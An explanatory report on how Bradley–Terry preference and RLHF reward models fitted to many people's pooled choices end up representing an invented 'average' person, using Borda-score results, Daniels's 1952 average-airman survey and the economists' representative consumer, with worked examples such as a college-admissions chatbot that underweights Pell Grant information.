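# Whose preferences a preference model represents when it is fitted to many people's choices

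## What a preference model is and who it could stand for

A preference model is a function that turns recorded choices into scores. People compare two options and pick one. An analyst then assigns each option a number, choosing the numbers that best fit the picks. A higher number means a more preferred option. Sports statisticians rank tennis players this way, and companies that build chatbots use preference models to train language models towards the answers people like.

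Most preference models are fitted to the choices of many people who disagree with each other, so the scores don't belong to anyone in particular. Readers often still treat them as the tastes of a typical user, and a developer may even ask a language model to describe that imagined person. Working out whom the scores describe takes a little arithmetic, and then some political theory, because "represent" has more than one meaning.

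### From choices to scores

The usual rule for fitting the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit the idea to Zermelo in 1929 and its formal statement to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Under this rule the chance of choosing option A over option B depends only on the gap between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

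When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a one-half chance of being chosen. As the gap between the scores widens, the higher-scoring option's chance rises towards 1, steeply at first and then hardly at all. This flattening matters later in the report.

Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 75 times out of 100, and B over C 60 times out of 100. Odds of three to one correspond to a score gap of ln 3, about 1.10, and odds of three to two to a gap of ln 1.5, about 0.41. The gaps add up, so A scores ln 4.5, about 1.50, higher than C. The model therefore predicts that people would choose A over C roughly 82 times out of 100, although nobody has compared the two.

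The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. Ten options make 45 pairs, each of which could have its own win rate. The model describes all 45 with nine free numbers by assuming one consistent ranking. As Fang and colleagues note, this assumption fails when preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

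An analyst can use the scores to predict choices or to rank the options. Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots, uses such scores to rank the chatbots on its leaderboard. The scores can also serve as a training goal. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program's behaviour and indicated the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward function to those judgments and likened the function to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates who will win.

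Applied to text, this method became reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model produces two answers to a prompt, and a hired worker picks the better one. The developer repeats this with many prompts and workers, then fits a reward model, which is a preference model used as the target in training, to their picks. The reward model usually has a language model inside it, so it can score any answer, including ones no worker has read. The developer then adjusts the original language model by trial and error until its answers score higher, while limiting how far it may drift from its earlier behaviour. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) call the reward model an optimisation target rather than an accurate representation of human values.

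### Many people, one set of scores

When one person makes all the choices, the scores have an owner, and the randomness in the formula covers that person's slips and changes of mind. RLHF ordinarily works on pooled data: the developer puts the choices of many people together without using who made which choice. The formula stays the same, but its randomness now has to absorb disagreement as well. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, define the pooled win probability as a plain average over the n people involved:

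pooled P(A over B) = [P₁(A over B) + … + Pₙ(A over B)] / n

A pooled rate of 75% can come from 100 people who each pick A three times out of four, or from 75 people who always pick A and 25 who always pick B. Both groups produce the same gap of 1.10, and they look identical in the pooled data. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, describes the outcome as a fit to an average rater who corresponds to no actual annotator.

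Keeping a record of who made each choice would help only where each person answers often enough to show a pattern. Arena's dataset of January 2024 held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, as Aiyer and Shao point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). Statisticians can use mixture models, which assume several hidden groups, each with its own set of scores, but these are hard to analyse and most reward models don't use them.

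### Four candidates for the person behind the scores

In a hypothetical example, a hundred chatbot users compare three answers to one question, which are 100, 300 and 600 words long. Each answer has a utility for each user, a number for how good it is for that person, including how strongly the person cares. Sixty users want 100 words and lose one point of utility for every hundred words beyond that. The other forty want 600 words and care more, so they lose two points for every hundred words short of that. Every user compares each pair equally often and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, with their own utilities as the scores.

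| | 100 words | 300 words | 600 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the 60 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Utility for each of the 40 | −10 | −6 | 0 |
| Average utility | −4.0 | −3.6 | −3.0 |
| Majority on each pair | beats both | beats one | beats neither |
| Utility for a person with average traits | −2.8 | 0 | −4.2 |
| Scores fitted to the pooled choices | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.23 |

If the scores stood for average utility, the 600-word answer would come first, because the forty care so much, but the fit ranks it last. Aiyer and Shao explain that pooled choices reveal the average of people's win probabilities rather than the average of their utility gaps, and the two averages can favor different answers. One of the forty who prefers the long answer by ten points picks it practically every time. At five points the same person would still pick it more than 99 times in 100, so the second five points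 barely change the data.

More data of the same kind does not solve this problem. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) construct a population in which a small minority cares intensely about one option and the majority mildly prefers everything else. The group sizes are balanced so that choices between any two options split exactly evenly. The minority's option has the highest average utility, but if each person makes one comparison, no method can do better than guess which option it is. Asking the same person the same question repeatedly does help. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to get right.

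In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) reach the compatible conclusion about training that a developer who must serve everyone with one model does best to aim at the average reward across types of user, which requires extra information about the annotators. More answers would also not distinguish a decisive person with mild tastes from a passionate one, because under the Bradley–Terry rule strength of feeling shows up only as consistency of choice.

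The model need not represent the majority on each pair, although the fit and the head count happen to put the answers in the same order here. If the sixty lost only 0.2 points per hundred extra words, they would all still prefer the short answer, but they would choose it less consistently. The pooled choices would then favour 600 words over 100 by about 56% to 44%, and the fitted model would rank the longer answer higher even though most people prefer the shorter one.

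Majorities can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and everyone chooses without error. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues show that no set of scores can match these rates. In a Bradley–Terry model, each two-thirds majority requires a score gap of ln 2, so the three gaps would sum to 3 ln 2, but the gaps around any closed loop must sum to zero. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, even though each pair has a clear majority favorite.

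A person with average traits would want 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 600 = 300 words. That person's favourite is every real user's second choice in the example, so it might be a decent compromise, but neither the real users' preferences nor the fitted scores match this person's preferences. The fitted scores differ because fitting averages people's choice probabilities, and someone with the average of their traits may choose quite differently.

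The last of the four candidates, and the only one that fits in general, is an invented person whose choices would best reproduce the data. Gölz and colleagues call this person a "mythical user". Economists have a similar idea in the representative consumer, a single imagined buyer who stands in for a whole market. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when the data break the Bradley–Terry assumption, the fit converges on the closest set of win rates that obeys it. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gauges how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, and give more weight to pairs that people compared more often.

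The invented person therefore depends partly on which comparisons workers are asked to make. If a developer shows some pairs more often than others, the fitted model can represent a different person, even though the workers and their tastes are the same. When the comparisons cover the options evenly, the model's scores rank the options by Borda score, the average share of comparisons an option wins.

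In the example, this person has only a weak preference, choosing 100 words over 600 about 60% of the time. Sixty of the real users would do so 99% of the time, and the other forty almost never. A careful reader might take the small gap between the scores as a sign that users are split, but actual reward models may not give smaller gaps when people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps whether annotators agreed or disagreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label.

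### Four senses of "represent"

Suppose, then, that the scores describe the invented person. Whether that person represents the hundred users depends on the sense of the word. In statistics, a model represents a group if it predicts the group's choices. Political theorists have distinguished other senses, and many of them start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises her views of the concept, most of which carry their own standard for judging a representative. Three of them bear on preference models: resembling people, serving their interests, and holding authority from them. (A fourth, symbolic representation, turns on whether people accept the representative.)

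The fitted model in the example predicts the group very well, with all three of its predicted win rates within half a percentage point of the pooled ones. It predicts individual users badly, because a forecast of 60% is either too high or too low for each of them. *PEBS* reports the same pattern in real data, where a single reward model loses accuracy on individual annotators even when its aggregate accuracy is high.

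A representative can also stand for people by resembling them, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation. This means looking like them or sharing their interests and experiences. The invented person doesn't resemble any of the hundred people, since none of them is anywhere near indifferent about length. A user chosen at random would at least resemble everyone in their own group, but would predict the pooled win rates far worse than the fitted scores do.

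Pitkin calls serving people's interests substantive representation. A chatbot that follows the fitted scores gives everyone the 100-word answer. Each of the forty then loses ten points, and average utility is −4, when −3 was available. The model predicts the group's choices almost perfectly, yet its top-scored answer has the lowest average utility of the three. This comparison also assumes that users' choices are a fair guide to their good, which they may not be. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a hypothetical smart pantry that records a user taking Doritos whenever they are on offer. The user would rather eat healthier food but gives in out of habit. A model fitted to those choices could predict every snack correctly without helping the user. Theorists also disagree about what counts as people's best interests in politics. Some define these as whatever people say they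 want, and others apply an objective standard.

A representative's authority depends on procedure. Pitkin's formalistic view covers how a representative comes to hold the position (authorisation) and whether constituents can punish a representative who ignores their wishes (accountability), but it sets no standard for how well the representative behaves in between. An elected delegate can misjudge every voter in the district and still hold the seat legitimately. A reward model may predict people's choices accurately without having any authority to represent them. A worker who picks the better of two answers has done a paid task, which does not authorise the resulting scores to represent the worker, let alone the users of the finished chatbot, who may never have compared anything. Better data would improve the predictions but would not supply authority, because authority has to come from some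 act of the people concerned, such as a vote, and they would need a way to take it back.

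## The average airman and the representative consumer

Long before anyone trained a chatbot, designers used a man with an average body to stand in for many people, and economists used a shopper whose purchases matched those of a whole market. The average man is easier to check, because anyone with a tape measure can look for a real person with his measurements.

### Ten measurements of 4,063 airmen

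In 1950 the US Air Force surveyed the bodies of its flying personnel. *Anthropometry of Flying Personnel* (Hertzberg, Churchill and Daniels, 1954) reports 132 measurements of more than 4,000 of them. Before it was published, Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the Aero Medical Laboratory, had used the data to argue against designers' habit of building things to the dimensions of an "average man".

*The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) starts with the example of a doorway. A door cut to the average height, about 5 feet 9 inches, makes roughly half the men stoop, whereas one cut for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% of them walk through upright. The average height doesn't work here, even though plenty of men are close to it, because a doorway has to suit tall men and the average doesn't show how tall they are.

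Average men become rare when a design depends on several dimensions at once. Daniels picked ten measurements that matter for clothing, though he wrote that cockpit measurements would have given much the same result. He counted a man as "approximately average" on a measurement if the man fell within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean (the standard deviation measures how widely the men varied). For stature, with a mean of 175.5 cm and a standard deviation of 6.2 cm, the range was 173.95 to 177.95 cm after rounding. Daniels admitted that any such definition is arbitrary, but this one includes the middle 25 to 30% of men on a typical measurement and usually spans at least a full clothing size. He then screened the men against the ten ranges one after another, dropping those who fell outside each range.

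| Measurement | Men in the average range, out of all 4,063 | Men left after this hurdle | Men left if the traits were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
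| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

No man was average on all ten. The last column shows why this is unsurprising. If the traits were independent, so that a man's chest gave no clue to his sleeve length, the chance of passing every hurdle would be the product of the separate chances:

P(average on all ten) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₀

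Multiplying ten 30% chances gives 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Daniels's actual counts give about three in a million, so the Air Force would have needed about 350,000 airmen to expect one who was average.

Body measurements are correlated, since tall men tend to have long arms and legs. Among the men in the average range for height and chest size, 47% also had an average sleeve length, compared with 31% of the whole sample. Because of such correlations, two men were still in the average range after nine traits, whereas the expected number would have been 0.05 if the traits were independent. If all ten traits were perfectly correlated, nearly a thousand men would have been average on every one.

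But correlations between traits have to be close to perfect before many men are average on every trait. Suppose two normally distributed traits have a strong correlation of 0.8. A man exactly average on one has only about a 38% chance of being within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean on the other. With ten such traits and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, the expected number of average men in a group of 4,063 is still below one.

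The count was exactly zero partly because of luck and the width of the ranges, and a slightly looser rule might have let one of the last two men through. Men who were average on every measurement would still have been rare. Daniels checked 100 measurements of one of those two men and found that only 62 fell in the middle 40% of the population, while 29 were smaller and 9 larger. So even one of the most average men in the sample was clearly off-centre on more than a third of his measurements. A typical-user profile that lists a population's tastes trait by trait has the same problem, because each added trait reduces the share of people who match the whole profile.

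For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether any man matches the average. A supply officer who needs a total can calculate it from the average and the number of men. For example, multiplying the mean height of the 4,063 men by their number gives their combined height, about 7.1 kilometres. Economists have mostly wanted totals too.

### One shopper for a whole market

The representative consumer has the whole population's income to spend and buys whatever gives the most utility at market prices. Economists choose this person's preferences so that the purchases equal aggregate demand, the total that all the real consumers buy. When they say that a representative consumer "exists", they mean that some consistent set of preferences would produce those totals, whether or not any real consumer holds them.

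Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, gives two reasons why macroeconomists adopted the representative consumer. They wanted their models to rest on individual choice, and they wanted each model economy to have one stable equilibrium, so that they could compare the economy before and after a change of policy. An economy with a single textbook consumer has such an equilibrium, but an economy with many may not.

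Theorists showed in the 1970s that total demand keeps only a few properties of individual demand. It varies smoothly with prices, respects the overall budget and depends only on relative prices, but otherwise it can take almost any form. A group can choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available, which a consistent individual never does. Treating the whole economy as one person avoids this problem.

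The assumption is exactly right under a condition that the economist W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953: everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way. Suppose one shopper would spend 10p of it on food and another 60p. Moving a pound from the first shopper to the second raises food spending by 50p, although prices and total income haven't changed. A single consumer with that total income would have no reason to buy more food, so no single consumer can represent the pair at every distribution of income.

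Written formally, consumer i with income yᵢ at prices p must buy

xᵢ = aᵢ(p) + b(p) · yᵢ

Tastes can differ from person to person through the term aᵢ, but b has to be the same for everyone. Total demand is then Σaᵢ(p) + b(p) · Y, where Y is total income, so it does not depend on how income is distributed. Economists call the graph of a person's purchases against income an Engel curve. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) state Gorman's result as a requirement that all Engel curves be straight lines with a common slope.

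They add that the resulting representative has a meaning for welfare, and a little algebra shows why. Under Gorman's condition, the highest utility that person i can reach takes the form

vᵢ = (yᵢ − fᵢ(p)) / g(p)

where fᵢ is a cost particular to that person and g is a price index common to everyone. The sum of these utilities is (Y − Σfᵢ(p)) / g(p), which depends only on prices and total income. The representative can take this sum as its own utility. A change that makes every real consumer better off must then make the representative better off as well.

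Hardly any population meets the condition, so Gorman's representative "almost never exists" (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev 2024, *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*). Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, define the representative somewhat differently, as an agent who inherits the structure of the population's preferences. They too find that such an agent exists only under strong restrictions on individual utility.

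Economists can relax the condition by letting the representative depend on how income is distributed. Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, did this to allow curved Engel curves and some differences in taste. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev consider populations in which each person divides their budget in the same proportions however rich they are. A representative of this looser kind always exists for such a population.

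The representative consumer's preferences give more weight to people with higher incomes. If one person has three quarters of all income and spends 20% of it on food, and another has the remaining quarter and spends 60% of it on food, their representative spends 30% on food. If their incomes were equal, the representative would spend 40%, even though neither person's tastes had changed.

### Kirman's case against the representative

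Kirman thought the representative consumer deserved "a decent burial". The idea lacked justification, since nothing guarantees that a crowd acts like one person, but he argued that it would mislead economists even if the representative's purchases matched consumers' total purchases.

A policy can change who the representative consumer is. Kirman cites Kupiec and Sharpe's model of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. The rule affects only some investors. A single investor can still reproduce the market's total behaviour after the rule takes effect, but that investor has different preferences from the one who matched it before. Studying the original investor's reaction therefore gives the wrong answer about how the rule affects the market.

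Another problem is that a failed prediction becomes hard to interpret. Economists found that total consumption responds less to changes in income than their theory predicted for a single far-sighted individual. Kirman points to a model by Clarida in which people of different ages each behave as the theory predicts, yet their total consumption is as smooth as in the real data. The puzzle may have come from treating the population as one person. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of varied households and tried to explain its totals as the decisions of a single household. That household needed unstable or otherwise odd preferences to match the totals.

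Kirman claims that the representative consumer can prefer one of two situations when every person it represents prefers the other. He illustrates this with a diagram of two people and two budgets. In a similar hypothetical example with numbers, the first shopper wants apples and bread only in equal amounts. The second is content with either one alone and values an apple at one and a half loaves.

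| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an apple, price of a loaf | £1, £1 | £2, £1 |
| Income of each shopper | £20 | £33 |
| First shopper buys | 10 apples, 10 loaves | 11 apples, 11 loaves |
| Second shopper buys | 20 apples (worth 30 loaves) | 33 loaves |
| Total | 30 apples, 10 loaves | 11 apples, 44 loaves |

Both shoppers are better off in situation 2. The first has an extra apple and an extra loaf, and the second has the equivalent of three more loaves.

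One possible representative values the first 11 apples at 3 loaves each, the next 19 at 1.9 loaves each and any further apples at half a loaf each. With £40 to spend at the first set of prices, this person buys 30 apples and 10 loaves. With £66 at the second set, an apple costs as much as two loaves, so the person stops at 11 apples and buys 44 loaves. These purchases match the totals in both situations. But the representative prefers situation 1, because moving there from situation 2 means gaining 19 apples, worth 36.1 loaves to this person, and giving up 34 loaves.

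The totals allow this because they don't determine the exact value of the 19 middle apples. The apples must be worth more than one loaf each, since the shoppers buy them at that price, and less than two. Any value in between fits the data, but any above about 1.79 loaves puts the representative at odds with both shoppers.

More data would show that this particular representative doesn't always match the shoppers' total purchases. At £1.70 an apple, it would keep buying apples well after the second shopper had switched entirely to bread. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, makes this objection to Kirman's diagram, where the representative matches the totals only at the two budgets shown. Jerison asks for a match at every price and every level of total income.

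Even then, a representative consumer can prefer a change that makes everyone it represents worse off. Kirman credits the first numerical example to a 1984 paper by Jerison, which appeared in a journal in 2023 as *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*. The disagreement in that example was so small that a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have removed it. Jerison's 1997 paper constructs a large one, in which two consumers have equal incomes and the price of one good doubles. Each consumer needs 75% more income to be as well off as before, but their representative needs only 12% more. If incomes rise by 40%, the representative is therefore better off than before the price change, while both consumers are worse off.

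The gap builds up as the price rises in small steps. At each step the representative needs extra income equal to the price rise times the total quantity bought. Jerison gave both consumers tastes that make them cut back sharply on the good once they are even slightly worse off than at the start. The two need compensation at different rates, so compensation based on their combined purchases soon leaves one of them a little short. That consumer cuts back, which lowers the total and makes the next step's compensation smaller. Soon both are worse off than at the start and buy almost none of the good, so the representative needs almost no extra income as the price keeps rising.

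### What an invented shopper is good for

Kirman wants economists to abandon the representative consumer, but Jerison doesn't go that far. The large conflict requires unusual tastes, including a good that both people buy less of as they get richer. Most macroeconomic models use a representative who divides the budget in the same proportions at any income, which keeps disagreements small. Jerison calculates that when one of two goods doubles in price, the compensation needed by one standard representative of this kind differs from what the real consumers need by at most about 6%. In his examples based on a well-known comparison of 3% and 6% economic growth, the largest gap was about 3.4%. He also notes that records of total demand over time rarely contradict the idea of a single consistent consumer.

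An economist who only wants to forecast total food spending can reasonably model the population as one consumer if extra income changes most people's purchases in similar ways, or if income shares stay steady. That consumer doesn't have to resemble any real person. Kirman himself reports a result by Grandmont in which greater variety in people's tastes makes total demand more regular. In the limit, the population buys exactly what one textbook consumer would buy, but Kirman remarks that this consumer still doesn't represent the individuals in any meaningful way.

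Economists run into trouble when they use the representative consumer to study anything other than totals. *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) notes that researchers who estimate demand still commonly assume a representative consumer whose preferences they can trace back to the population's, although they usually can't in the linear demand models it examines. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that populations with different tastes can produce identical total demand yet gain different amounts of welfare from the same price change. In their setting, the representative consumer's utility gives the lowest estimate of the welfare gain that is consistent with total demand.

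Whether a representative consumer has a real person's preferences, predicts the group's choices and is a reliable guide to its welfare are therefore three separate questions. Jerison's representative predicts every purchase perfectly but fails as a guide to the group's welfare. Under Gorman's condition, a representative succeeds at both, even if no real person has its preferences. A real person can also share everyone's preferences and still predict the group's choices badly, a possibility Kirman raises for populations with identical tastes. Suppose a thousand people would each spend their first £100 on bread and anything beyond that on luxuries. If each has £100, they buy only bread, but if one of them has the whole £100,000, that person spends £99,900 on luxuries. Similarly, accurate prediction of pooled choices doesn't establish that a preference model has any real person's preferences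 or that it is a reliable guide to the group's welfare.

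## A college-admissions assistant trained on pooled choices

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a hypothetical company to show how a preference model can fail as a guide to welfare. The company has a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college, and trains it by RLHF on customers' choices of which answers are more helpful. Some comparisons involve information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers without that information, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This helps the richer students slightly, but the poorer ones lose information they relied on to work out how to pay for college.

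### The example in numbers

The paper doesn't assign utilities to the two kinds of answer, so the example below uses made-up ones. It assumes that every student always picks the answer that is better for them.

| | Answer with grant information | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the richer 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for each of the poorer 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average utility | 2.0 | 0.8 |
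| Share of comparisons won | 20% | 80% |
| Fitted Bradley–Terry score | 0 | 1.39 |

The answer with grant information has the higher average utility, because 0.2 × 10 is more than 0.8 × 1. But it wins only a fifth of the comparisons, so the fitted model gives it the lower score. A score gap of ln 4, about 1.39, reproduces the other answer's 80% win rate exactly, so the lower score isn't a statistical error.

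Including the information is better on average if it is worth more than four points to each poorer student, but it wins 20% of comparisons whether it is worth five points or five thousand.

Training can then shrink the minority's share much further. In an idealised version of RLHF, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the chance that the trained chatbot gives an answer follows the rule

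new chance ∝ old chance × e^(β × score)

where β sets how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores. Suppose the chatbot originally included the grant information half the time. With β = 1 it does so 20% of the time, with β = 2 about 6%, and with β = 5 about once in a thousand answers. If the chatbot has no way of telling students' incomes apart, a student who needs the grant is no more likely to hear about it than one who doesn't.

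### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues call a student's income "hidden context", by which they mean any information that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the preference model. They write the utility of option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The preference model gives each option a single score that can't vary with z, and the data contain only pooled win rates:

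P(a over b) = the share of contexts z in which u(a, z) > u(b, z)

with ties counting as half a win.

Differences between people are only one kind of hidden context. An annotator's choices may also depend on the day of the week, or a company may combine choices that workers made under two different sets of instructions. Random error also counts if z, the hidden context, stands for whatever made a person misjudge an answer that day. All of these reach the model in the same form, as a win rate between 0 and 100%.

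Context is hidden only if the model can't read it. If a student's question mentions that their parents earn very little, the model can learn to score grant information higher in replies to similar questions. The problem in the example arises when students ask the same question but need different answers.

### Why the scores follow Borda

The paper's main theorem is that a Bradley–Terry fit to data with hidden context ranks the options by Borda score, their average share of wins. The proof uses a property of the best fit. If the model predicted fewer wins for an option than it really has, raising that option's score slightly would improve the fit, and if it predicted too many, lowering the score would. At the best fit, the two totals must therefore match for every option a:

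Σ σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ P(a over b), summing over all the other options b

Here σ is the logistic function, so with one comparison against each rival, the left side is the number of wins the model predicts and the right side is the number observed.

Now suppose that A wins more comparisons than B but has an equal or lower score. The model then predicts at most as many wins for A as for B against every other option, and it predicts that A wins at most half of their direct comparisons. Its predicted total for A therefore can't exceed its total for B. But the predicted totals equal the observed ones, and A's observed total is higher, so A must have the higher score.

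Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo. Like Bradley and Terry after him, he assumed that the Bradley–Terry rule generated the choices. The ranking result doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to people who disagree.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from all the options, and no limits on the score each option can have. Comparing some pairs more often than others can change the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, because an option that always won would otherwise have no finite best score. According to Stanford's textbook chapter, if different groups of annotators compare different pairs, the effective Borda score depends on which group compared which pairs.

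Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because they compute every score with the same parameters, so raising one answer's score changes the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) considers models whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and finds that they can't implement Borda. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every annotator prefers one answer to another but such a model, once fitted, ranks them the other way round. Borda never does this, since an answer that everybody prefers to another also wins more comparisons. The theorem is best read as describing reward modelling under ideal conditions, and actual reward models may behave worse.

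### A majority favourite that comes second

The Pell Grant example can look like a minority simply being outvoted, because the Borda ranking and the majority always agree when there are only two answers. With three options they can disagree. Suppose 60% of people rank the options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival with 60% of the vote, but B gets the highest fitted score. The scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

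| | Actual win rate | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B comes first because everybody prefers it to C, which raises its average win rate to 70%, compared with 60% for A. The model also wrongly predicts that most people would choose B over A. Each of its three predictions is off by about 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel out for each option, which is enough to satisfy the equation above. For example, the model underestimates A's wins against B and overestimates its wins against C by the same amount.

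In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) produced this result by training a language model. They simulated 2,048 choices by a population with the same pattern of rankings, using a prompt that asked for a favourite among three colours. Blue stood for A, red for B and green for C. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by standard RLHF, and it answered red almost every time. When they repeated the experiment without green, which was nobody's favourite, the model answered blue almost every time, although the simulated people's preferences between red and blue had not changed. A second method, which uses the win rates without turning them into scores, led to blue in both cases. The experiment shows that the theorem's result can occur in real training, at least with one-word answers and simulated voters, but not how often commercial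 reward models go against a majority's preference.

B isn't obviously the wrong answer, since 40% of the people rank A last and nobody ranks B below second. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda rewards broad acceptability, and they mention the standard complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general point that every method of fitting preferences amounts to a collective decision rule, so developers choose such a rule even when they pick a method for convenience.

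Developers can also switch rules without noticing. According to Halpern and colleagues, many of them collect several people's labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the model. The fitted model then ranks options by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the three-option example, A would come first because it beats two rivals and B beats only one. This would be worse than pooling for the students who need grants, because keeping only the majority's choice would remove their 20% of the choices from the data before fitting.

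Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, answer the criticism that RLHF ignores majorities by proving that it respects them under certain assumptions. Dong and colleagues summarise the result as holding when a single evaluator labels each comparison. Every win rate in the data is then either 0 or 100%, so an option's number of wins equals the number of rivals it beats. But the result concerns the majority of labels, which can differ from the majority of people when each pair has only one label. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the one person who compared them may be among the 40% who prefer B.

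Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives people a reason to lie. In the three-option example, the 60% can't help A any further by answering honestly, but they can hurt B by claiming to prefer C to it. If just over a third of them do so, B's average falls below 60% and A comes first. An annotator who understood the fitting method could therefore help a favourite answer by lying about comparisons that don't include it.

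### When the fit matches average utility

Under some conditions, the fitted scores do rank the options by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues split each option's utility into its average and a deviation that depends on the hidden context. The ranking is correct if the deviations are independent across options and follow the same distribution. They also require that small differences between two deviations be possible, which rules out some odd cases. A single annotator who misjudges every answer by a random amount of similar size would meet these conditions. The errors affect all the answers alike, so the better answer is more likely to win each comparison.

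The admissions example breaks the condition in two ways. Income changes the value of the grant information far more than the value of leaving it out, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.4. The two deviations also aren't independent, because the students who gain most from the information gain nothing from its absence. The condition will often fail in these ways when people want different things, so a method that works well with careless annotators may not work when annotators disagree.

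The fit can go wrong even when majorities prefer the option with higher average utility, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with another three-option case. A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities prefer the option with higher average utility in every pair, and A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. But B wins 90% of its comparisons with C, which raises its average win rate to 65%, against 60% for A. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a developer who wanted to follow the majority and one who wanted to maximise average utility would both choose A.

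A better fitting method wouldn't solve the problem in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two populations and two options, with option A worth 0 to everyone.

| | B's utility for half the people | B's utility for the other half | Average utility of B | B chosen over A |
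|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

B is better than A on average in the first population and worse in the second, yet the two populations produce identical data. Any method that gives the same output for the same data must be wrong about at least one population. Asking people again helps when they choose with some randomness, but not here, because each person would give the same answer again. Some methods can still guarantee a fraction of the best achievable average utility, and theorists call the worst-case loss "distortion".

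To do better, a developer needs another kind of information. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if people could report their utilities directly, an ordinary least-squares fit to the reports would converge on average utility. But one student's rating of 10 may not mean the same as another's. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a person takes to make a comparison can give a less direct clue to how strongly they feel.

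### How intense preferences lose weight

Siththaranjan and colleagues also derive a formula that shows exactly what happens to strong feelings. For each person z, let F_z turn a utility into a percentile, that is, its position among that person's utilities for all the options. Then

Borda score of a = average over people of F_z(u(a, z))

Average utility is the same expression without F_z. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore behaves as if each person had reported percentiles instead of utilities.

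Percentiles shrink the differences between options at the extremes. If a person's utilities for the options follow a normal distribution, moving from an average option to one that is a standard deviation better raises the percentile from 50 to 84. An equal improvement from two standard deviations above average to three raises it by only about two points. With just two options, a percentile can show only which one the person prefers, so a poorer student's ten-point need counts exactly as much as a richer student's one-point annoyance.

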